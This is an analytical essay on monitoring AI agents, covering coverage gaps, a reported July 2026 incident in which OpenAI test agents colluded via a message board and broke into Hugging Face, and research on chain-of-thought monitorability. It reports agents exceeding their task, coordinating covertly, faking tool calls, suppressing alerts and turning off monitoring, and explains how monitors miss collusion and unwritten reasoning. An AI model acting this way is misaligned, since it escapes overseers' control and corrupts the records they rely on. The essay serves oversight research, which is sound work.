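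share of misbehaviour covered = c / (c + k(1 − c))

The next table applies this formula to the coverage figures for OpenAI. The values of k are invented.

| Traffic covered | Misbehaviour covered, k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 99.2% | 99.2% | 93% | 71% |
| 94% | 94% | 61% | 24% |
| 75% | 75% | 23% | 6% |

The difference between 94% and 75%, the two ends of METR's range, matters much more when k is large. k can also be below 1. If the uncovered agents mostly summarise documents and misbehave a tenth as often as the rest (k = 0.1), the monitored 75% of traffic would contain 97% of the misbehaviour.

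There are some reasons to expect k to be above 1. People build custom setups for unusual work, which is often riskier. People who neglect logging may also neglect other precautions. For example, the subagents of the agent that deleted the jobs had neither monitoring nor permission checks. An agent trying to avoid detection would also presumably choose an unmonitored route if it had identified one.

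The commentary on Anthropic's August report claims that the cyber incidents behind the company's higher misalignment rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. In those incidents, Claude models took unauthorised actions against real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) doesn't give a sampling rate, but concedes that the company's monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Nothing suggests that the models sought out the gap in monitoring. Anthropic says that cyber evaluations reward persistence and creative ways round obstacles, that testers run them many thousands of times, and that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

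In one set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge (about 8%) led to autonomous action against real targets. OpenAI's monitor raised around 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of ordinary coding transcripts, or at most one in 10,000. The comparison is very rough because the models, safeguards and definitions of harm differ, and the Institute had deliberately given the models internet access. But it suggests that 10 and 50 are not extreme values for k.

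I would not infer much from where the known incidents occurred, however. An attack on an outside company can come to light without any monitor, while a monitor may stop a similar attack in covered traffic before it becomes an incident. Both effects make uncovered activity look worse than it is. A better way to estimate k is to run the monitor on a random sample of traffic that is logged but not monitored. If it finds nothing in 1,000 transcripts, the rate of the misbehaviour it can recognise is probably below 0.3%. Even Anthropic's sparse sampling is useful for this, though a sample can't include agents that leave no log.

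### A second monitor on the covered traffic

An OpenAI researcher said in March that several different models, some of them older, already monitor each transcript. Using several models can catch more problems in the transcripts they receive, but not in activity that is never sent to them.

In the example with 154 harmful transcripts, suppose the first monitor detects 80% of the 94 it receives, or about 75. Adding a second monitor with the same detection rate and independent errors would raise that to about 90. More monitors could add at most four, and the other 60 transcripts would remain unread. If the company instead sent the missing traffic to the first monitor, it would catch about 48 of those 60, roughly three times the 15 gained by adding the second monitor.

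A monitor can sometimes catch an agent creating a coverage gap, though. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new workload with monitoring turned off. The activity inside the workload was a coverage blind spot, but the launch was recorded, so failing to act on it was a failure of discrimination or response. OpenAI has since told its automatic reviewer, which checks Codex agents' actions, to block attempts to disable monitoring. A better monitor on the existing channel can therefore prevent some coverage gaps, but only those that begin with an action the channel records.

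### What the companies have changed

OpenAI announced wider monitoring requirements in August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Monitoring became mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a stronger model, it became mandatory whenever the model uses tools. The unmonitored workloads that OpenAI disclosed in October show that a requirement does not establish how much activity is actually monitored. The company now plans to require an argument that monitoring is adequate for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short.

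Anthropic says it has extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use involving its frontier models, but gives no percentage. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Those controls might have prevented the deleted-jobs case, in which one person's setup was neither logged nor monitored.

### Why coverage stops short

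Complete coverage takes a lot of computing. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new system at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, even though a lightweight first check selects what gets a closer look. Srikumar and Nguyen note that network security teams faced a similar problem and turned to sampling, for example by logging one packet of data in every thousand. Srikumar and Nguyen believe engineering budgets currently determine what gets monitored, and they recommend that companies instead concentrate monitoring on the deployments where failure would do the most damage.

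This advice could lower the share of traffic monitored while raising the share of misbehaviour covered. A company that monitors only the fifth of its traffic containing four fifths of the misbehaviour does much better than the 23% in the table for a company that monitors three quarters. But it is hard to know in advance which fifth that is. Anthropic had focused on internal coding agents, but the problems arose in evaluations.

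Privacy limits coverage of customers' traffic, because some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. The company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. It says it has caught several real attacks this way. A customer such as a hospital may have good reasons not to let Anthropic keep its data.

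Another firm can also hold the records. Anthropic's three July disclosures concerned an environment run by an outside evaluator. The company now asks such partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and to stop any run that leaves its permitted scope. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for agent logs that would list which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. This would make the logs easier to combine, but the firms would still have to agree to share them.

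### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months in most cases. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Systems that decide who gets a job interview or a loan are high-risk, but systems that write code for an AI company generally are not, so these requirements would probably not apply to most of the agents described above.

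The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start of the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires a record but doesn't require a monitor to read it. The Act deals with human oversight separately. Even if a bank logged every step its agent took in turning down a loan, a reviewer might not be able to tell whether the agent had made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the applicant.

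## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: what was unseen, seen and ignored

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this; they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant them to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

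*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had left messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software packages. Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They believed that an automated scorer would search their transcripts for cheating, and they hoped Hugging Face's systems held clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out.

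### What OpenAI saw, and when

The table lists the signals that could have alerted OpenAI, starting with the training runs in which agents first misused the package server.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Channel and reader | What followed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April to late May | Agents in training leave files, then messages, on the server | Server storage and transcripts; no known reader | Nothing known | Probably coverage |
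| About 26 May | An agent uses the message board and reaches the internet | Channel unknown; an internal team | Unknown | Probably response |
| 27 June | Agents scan the research network | Security monitoring tool; on-call staff | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and let the test run | Response |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the server down | OpenAI's monitoring systems; incident responders | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | Response, in part |
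| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet, start a new board and share Hugging Face logins | Transcripts and server storage; no known reader at the time | Nothing | Coverage |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | The same unread records at OpenAI; Hugging Face's own systems | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July | Coverage, at OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | Public blog post; OpenAI staff | OpenAI asked whether the breach affected its own data | Coverage: the transcripts were still unread |
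| 19 July | Agents make unusual calls to identity systems | Security monitoring tool; incident responders | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later | None in detection, but a slow response |
| 20 July | Hugging Face logins turn up in files the agents had stored | Stored files and Hugging Face's records; investigators at both companies | OpenAI connected the two incidents | None |

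The first entry is uncertain because accounts differ on whether OpenAI monitored training at the time. If a monitor read those transcripts and didn't flag them, this was a discrimination failure.

The team that saw an agent on the internet in late May recognised that OpenAI did not allow this. OpenAI does not say what the team did next, but agents were still passing messages through the server in June. The delay also affected the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the July attack. OpenAI had trained it while the earlier message board and internet access were available, and it had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting round restrictions. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

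The clearest failure of response followed the alert of 27 June. Staff worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server to pass messages to each other and to reach other systems, but advised that the run did not need to stop. They had identified the activity correctly and judged it tolerable, so this was not a failure of discrimination. OpenAI gives no reason for that judgement. Perhaps staff were used to alarming activity from agents whose task was to attack software.

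After the server failed on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used and told the software's developer, but did not address the agents' behaviour. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. The first agents in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and about three hours later agents were on the internet again.

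From 8 to 13 July the transcripts recorded the attack, but no monitor read them. This was a coverage blind spot, like the log on the online shop's test server. The network security tool, which was in use both before and after the attack, may have had a discrimination blind spot for the same behaviour. The agents' outside traffic passed through a server that normally fetched software, so the attack may have looked like routine downloads. OpenAI does not say what the tool received.

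As far as anyone knows, no alert ended the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. The alert that led OpenAI to the incident came a week later and concerned the agents' actions on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI even without that alert, because its investigators had already found the name of OpenAI's server in their records.

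### Would the production guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI claims that guardrails it uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". The evidence it offers about several safeguards varies a lot in strength.

The classifiers that screen customers' requests would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs. But ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so an agent that did exactly as instructed would presumably have set off the same classifiers as one that attacked Hugging Face. A high detection rate would therefore have come with a very high false-alarm rate, and blocking the flagged outputs would have stopped the test as well as the attack.

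The standing instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses for Codex are another safeguard. In preliminary experiments, they reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its previous level. This is good evidence about prevention, but not about whether a monitor would have noticed the remaining attacks.

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer for Codex, which checks tool calls that need special permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. That may be enough, since an attack takes many steps. If the reviewer had a 60% chance of catching each dangerous action, independently of the others, it would miss ten in a row about once in 10,000 attempts. However, OpenAI doesn't report how many transcripts it tested or how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions. Replaying old transcripts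 also can't show what such a persistent model would have tried after the reviewer blocked it.

OpenAI's strongest claim is that if the chain-of-thought monitor it had in place by August had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's internal systems at 04:38 on 11 July, so the monitor would have had to page the team by early on 10 July, when the main message board was more than a day old.

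OpenAI gives no test results for this claim, but the transcripts make it believable. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor would not have needed much subtlety to flag it. One agent, for example, wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board.

However, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They asked it for a full account of events, which is harder than raising an alarm, but their experience is a reason not to assume that a model will read such transcripts correctly.

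Their investigation did not check OpenAI's claim. The effectiveness of safeguards was outside its scope, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The separate METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring did not cover changes made after 21 July, so it can't confirm or refute the claim either. It did find a flaw that, according to The Straits Times, agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

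If OpenAI's claim holds, the July miss was a coverage failure, because a monitor of the kind OpenAI already had would have recognised the attack if it had received the transcripts. The same may not be true of later models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the UK institute's pre-release model tests, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

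### Behaviour spread across many agents

A monitor that receives every transcript can still miss collusion if it reads each one separately. Suppose the online shop has two agents that each upload a backup every night, at one o'clock or two o'clock with equal chance. If the agents are colluding, they always choose the same hour. Each agent's log looks like a series of coin tosses either way, so the total variation distance for a single log is zero, however many nights it covers. Someone who compared the logs of colluding agents would see ten matches in ten nights, which independent agents would produce with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

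This is a coverage blind spot, even though monitors read every line of both logs. The evidence is the match between the logs, and no monitor receives both. Adding a second monitor to each log would not help unless something compared the hours in the two logs. If a monitor received both logs and overlooked the match, that would be a discrimination blind spot and a recoverable miss. A company that counts transcripts one at a time could report 100% coverage and still have this gap.

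The July agents were much less subtle. A monitor reading each transcript separately would probably have caught many of them, but it could easily have missed how large and organised the group was. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. If a monitor had rated each one as a moderate case of cheating, staff might have received hundreds of moderate alerts and no severe ones.

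To get results that would help other agents, some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task. A run that crashes this way can look like an ordinary failure to anyone who doesn't know what the other agents learned from it.

Reading transcripts together is expensive. The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each, though a routine monitor would not need to study them so closely. Comparing every pair of transcripts would take about 845,000 comparisons.

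Monitoring the places that many agents use, such as the package server, takes fewer resources. By the time OpenAI copied the server's contents on 20 July, it held about 1.2 million entries beginning with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. A count of new entries could have shown that something was wrong. The outage of 4 July was also a group-level signal, because the agents' combined traffic caused it. But agents can move elsewhere. Some also exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, and a count of the server's entries would have missed those exchanges.

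### Agents that tampered with the record

Wijk and colleagues used the message board to test how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' workspaces reset, apparently by accident.

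At least 20% of the agents also showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the log showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones, so 7% is a minimum. In the cases they saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than human reviewers, though a false log also misleads human reviewers.

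OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the fakes in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The graders and monitors may read a different log, or OpenAI may mean that no agent managed to change an entry after it was logged, which would fit what Wijk and colleagues found. If the monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, the statement is wrong.

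A faked tool call creates a coverage blind spot because the log no longer shows what the agent did. This is worse than a missing entry because it also hides the gap. In the July intrusion, the agents had to prepare each deception through steps that were logged, so a monitor could have caught them at that stage. They also discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, which helps a monitor only as long as models write such plans down.

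In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that companies should treat everything an agent outputs as untrusted, including its transcript, and should treat the systems that record and display that output as security-critical. He grants that current AI systems are still relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour. But the 956 stored secrets that the agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them.

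One way to follow Rein's advice would be to use a program that the agent can't access to record each command as it runs and sign the entry, so that anyone could detect later changes to it. The agents began signing messages on their board after some impersonated others.

The channel that carries alerts from the monitor to reviewers also needs protection. Help Net Security reports that in one of two cases OpenAI disclosed in October, an agent suppressed the monitor's alerts, so the monitor kept recording findings that nobody received. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, and no automatic system stopped either run.

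### What OpenAI plans to change

Much of OpenAI's plan is to prevent misbehaviour by isolating test environments more strictly and training its models further. This should leave less to detect, but it doesn't address either kind of blind spot.

In August, OpenAI announced wider monitoring requirements to improve coverage. If the monitors work as the company claims, these requirements would close the gap that existed from 8 to 13 July. OpenAI is also adding sensors to its machines and setting a common minimum of network and identity monitoring across its research systems.

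The main measure aimed at discrimination is the deception-based tripwire, such as a fake password that no honest agent has a reason to use. If a harmful agent uses it, the agent's record differs from a benign one, so an otherwise unrecoverable miss becomes recoverable. Tripwires need careful placement in a hacking test, where an honest agent might try any password it finds.

OpenAI's new response rules deal most directly with what went wrong in June. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. Staff paged about a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have required the staff who handled the June alert to stop the run, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, and a pause within the hour would have come before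 the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

Stopping a run can still take much longer than detecting a problem. Rein links to OpenAI's account of a later case in which monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI is working on tools to stop evaluations quickly and to terminate them automatically if nobody answers a page, though automatic termination would not have helped in that case because somebody had already answered.

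The plan covers group behaviour less thoroughly. OpenAI will treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate, but it does not describe a monitor that reads many transcripts together. A monitor that reads each transcript separately could notice an agent writing to a message board, as many did in July, but it could not detect the shop's colluding agents because it would not compare the times of their backups.

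## Computation that does not appear in the written reasoning

OpenAI's claim that its chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the Hugging Face attack depends on the agents having written openly about what they were doing. Other agents may not do so, because a chain of thought records only part of what a model computes.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the text so far goes through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on long lists of numbers called activations. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass through the network. A monitor of the chain of thought receives only the chosen token from each pass.

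Tokens can hold far less information than activations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes an example network with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, whose layers each use a list of 2,048 numbers per token. Choosing one token from that vocabulary conveys at most about 17 bits. If each number takes up 16 bits, one layer's list for one token takes up about 33,000 bits.

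Most of those bits would be useless to a monitor, which only needs the reasoning behind a harmful act. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this kind of monitoring requires that whenever a model succeeds at a misaligned action that needs reasoning, the chain of thought contains the incriminating reasoning in a form the monitor can read.

### Reasoning left out and reasoning that misleads

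A model can leave incriminating reasoning out of what it writes, or write something misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has examples of both.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra cheats on a task without writing any reasoning, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought has nothing to judge, which is a coverage blind spot.

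Misleading descriptions appeared in Impossible Coding Tasks, a test where models sometimes cheat by working around a constraint. Sol tended to describe this explicitly as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described it as normal modularisation, the practice of splitting a program into separate parts. Astra's workarounds were in the text, but the monitor missed them more often than Sol's, so this is a discrimination blind spot. The miss is recoverable because a reader who kept the constraint in mind could see what the "modularisation" was for. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to where the monitor set the boundary between cheating and honest work, and does not claim that Astra meant to conceal anything.

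Some cases combine the two kinds of blind spot. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought omitted that influence and gave a plausible medical argument that looked independent of the opinion. Even an ideal reader might not be able to detect the influence from that one chain of thought, because a model that had reached the same answer on the merits could have written the same argument. OpenAI detected it with evidence from outside the chain of thought, by comparing Astra's answers with and without the opinion.

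### The hint experiments

Anthropic used this kind of comparison in 2025 to test whether reasoning models mention the hints they use. Its researchers asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint at the answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Often it did not. The models in that study are now old, but other researchers have repeated the experiment on newer ones.

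In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the hinted answer over the correct one. Young checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking or in the answer it showed the user. In 11.8% of these cases, or about 1,240, it acknowledged the hint in neither. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed more than half of the cases.

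The models' disclosures depended on the hint. When a professor had suggested the answer, they acknowledged the professor's authority in both the thinking and the final answer 58.8% of the time. With hints that Young classes as unethical, they most often (62.7% of the time) mentioned the hint in the thinking but not in the answer. A company that gives its monitor only final answers therefore has a large coverage gap. Adding the thinking would close most of that gap, but the 11.8% would remain.

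Choosing the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint was responsible, since a model may reach the same answer unaided. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses a score that allows for this. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one, the hint accounts for at least (80 − 60)/80, or a quarter, of the correct answers given with it. A monitor that attributes at least a quarter of those answers to the hint scores 100%, while one that attributes only a tenth scores 40%. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every correct answer to the hint would also score 100%.

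### Monitors with and without the reasoning

In December 2025 OpenAI researchers introduced a broader set of tests, which OpenAI later used on Astra. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The question may be whether a hint affected the first model's answer, which steps it took to solve a problem, or whether its output has some property, such as containing code that cheats on its tests. The experimenters vary whether the monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or everything.

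OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying its detection rate by the share of benign cases it clears. A perfect monitor scores 1, one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

In the December tests, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions alone, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Highly destructive actions are often enough on their own to reveal misbehavior. The reasoning matters more in cases such as deliberately poor research, where the actions can look just like those of a model that lacks the ability to do better.

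Both findings held in the tests of Astra, but OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths. The difference narrowed as the chains got longer. It was largest at ordinary settings, because Astra writes much less than Sol at medium effort. Monitors with access to everything also did worse on Astra at most lengths.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but only partly because Astra was more open. In two tests, Astra's final answers more often cited the material that had influenced them. In a third, Astra scored better because it was worse at concealing a violation. In two others, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

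OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on the same day, acknowledges that monitorability has decreased but says the findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In those tests, Astra evaded monitors more often than Sol did, mainly monitors that read only its chain of thought. But the lower scores described above came from tests in which nobody asked Astra to evade monitoring. The overview's better-supported point is that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests, so there may be less misbehaviour for monitors to miss.

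Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models questions and told them how to write their reasoning, for example using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked for the name of an official with an odd nickname and told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Recalling a name takes little reasoning, but the example shows that the text may have little to do with the computation behind an answer.

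People outside OpenAI may have even less reasoning to read. AISI found that the reasoning summaries available to it were missing for up to 80% of some long simulated cyber runs. A monitor that relied on those summaries would have had a coverage gap even if Astra had written down all its reasoning.

### Solving problems without writing

Researchers measure how much a model can work out before it writes anything by making it answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* did this with fairly easy maths problems. It estimated each model's "time horizon" without a chain of thought, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. The human times are rough because another model, Opus 4.5, estimated how long each problem would take a typical entrant in a mathematics competition.

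AISI put Astra's time horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6, but warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used a wider set of 37 benchmarks, but Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the set had too few hard tasks to show where Astra starts to fail. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the standard calculation gave two and a half hours, with almost no upper limit. The experimenters then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on them, and got 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

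One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of real tasks that take people two to four hours. The imaginary benchmarks do lower the estimate a lot, so the lower end of the range is better supported than the upper end. The times behind the average also vary widely by task, from about 15 seconds for one kind of number puzzle to over two hours for judging from another agent's actions whether it was committing sabotage.

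A 50% success rate is also not much use to an agent that needs to be right. Astra's horizon falls to about a minute and a half at 80% reliability. If a covert plan required an agent to solve three problems without writing out its reasoning, with a 50% chance of success on each, it would get all three right about one time in eight.

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani made up questions that require several facts in sequence, to rule out memorised problems. One group of questions takes the inventor a city's airport is named after and asks which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions in this group differ in how they identify the city.

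| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani ran each version 20 or 50 times, too few to distinguish 70% from 62%. But the overall decline is clear and suggests that Astra was working through the steps until it reached a limit. Across all 24 questions, he estimates this limit at roughly four or five steps for Astra and two or three for Sol. Both models failed every time on a short coded message.

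Subramani thinks that a person who knew the facts could answer any of the general-knowledge questions in under two minutes. Astra often gets these wrong, yet it solves maths problems that take people half an hour. How long a problem takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a model can take in sequence. A person may spend most of the half hour trying approaches one at a time, while a network can probably try many at once.

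Extra text can improve a model's answers even if the text contains no reasoning. In a test by the researchers who produced the 37-benchmark estimate, adding the numbers 1 to 500 to each prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by about 12 percentage points from a baseline of 77%. The extra tokens presumably let the network do more calculations in parallel, which someone reading the prompt could not see.

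### Why long reasoning should have to be written down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, distinguishes a model's propensity to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. Training or instructions can change the propensity. But if a task can't be done without written reasoning, a model has to leave a record to succeed at it, whatever its goals. This is the best reason to think that the amount of computation missing from the chain of thought is limited.

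The argument depends on how information moves through a transformer, the standard design for language models. Within a pass, each layer builds on the one below it. Later tokens can also use the activations of earlier tokens, but only from lower layers. The top layer's output can return to the bottom layer only as a token. So if a computation needs more sequential steps than the layers provide, some intermediate result has to pass through the text.

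Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by breaking a network's calculation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest sequence of operations between one readable point, such as a token, and the next, in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can happen at the same time don't lengthen the sequence. For example, adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions but only ten steps, because the network can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

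For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate that this depth is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, so an ordinary transformer can't gain much unwritten depth by reading or writing more.

These figures are upper limits, and a model may use far fewer steps. Thousands of additions and multiplications may amount to only a few steps of what a person would call reasoning. The figures also depend on which points are counted as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count tokens as readable because models learn to write by imitating people, but they warn that this assumption weakens as companies do more training that rewards the chain of thought only for solving hard problems.

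OpenAI tested the argument on maths problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. It asked Astra and Sol to solve these secretly while doing a software task. Neither solved them without being detected. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it can normally solve. Astra solved those, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and actions always detected the extra work. This supports the argument, although OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths, and in real use developers seldom know what kind of secret task a monitor should look for.

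### How much harm needs long reasoning?

Even if the argument is right, it applies only to harm that takes a lot of sequential thought. The online shop's agent would need very little sequential thought to let refunds with an empty currency field skip approval. Subramani guesses that simple deliberate underperformance takes at most three steps, that underperformance which survives a serious investigation takes many more, and that escaping a company's control takes a lot. He stresses that these are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured how many steps each one takes.

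A commenter on the 37-benchmark estimate worried that an agent could repeat short bouts of unwritten planning any number of times during a long task. Repetition helps an ordinary transformer less than this suggests, because a later bout can build on an earlier one's conclusion only if that conclusion appears in the text or in something the agent stores, such as a file. A long plan therefore still has to leave traces, although a model might word them so they look unrelated to the plan. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can reason in coded text.

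Measurements of depth also don't predict very well what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI responded to worries about Astra by saying that its computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet in the tests in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Astra's horizon without a chain of thought was about seven times GPT-4's and four times Sol's. The tester later found that on some simple problems Astra could predict the result with statistical shortcuts instead of doing every step. This matters for explaining how Astra works, but it makes little difference to a monitor, because the shortcuts don't appear in the text either.

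The depth limit therefore still holds, but models can do more within it than its supporters might have hoped. For now, it protects well against long covert plans but poorly against short acts of sabotage.

### Architectures that reason without text

The limit also depends on a network's design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how opaque serial depth would grow in several alternatives to the ordinary transformer.

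| Design | What the depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The number of layers, and very slowly the length of the text |
| Recurrent network, which carries an internal state from token to token | The number of layers plus the length of the text |
| Latent chain of thought, which feeds activations back in instead of tokens | The number of layers times the number of unwritten thoughts |
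| Memory of stored activations that lasts between queries | No fixed limit |

If a model like Gemma 3 27B used a latent chain of thought with 1,000 unwritten thoughts, the ceiling on its unwritten computation would rise roughly a thousandfold, to over 11 million steps. This would remove most of its need to write out its reasoning. The calculation assumes that nobody can read the unwritten thoughts, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether researchers could translate them into words.

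Astra reportedly uses a milder change called looping, in which the text goes through the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. Two loops double the depth, but Subramani suspects that they help more than the doubling implies. In an ordinary network, if the need for a certain fact emerges only in the upper layers, the lower layers that could have retrieved it have already run. On a second loop, they can retrieve it. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" and notes that more than two loops gave barely any gains in Nanbeige 4.2, a model with published weights. But his evidence is about performance and training cost, so it is little help in estimating how much reasoning goes unwritten.

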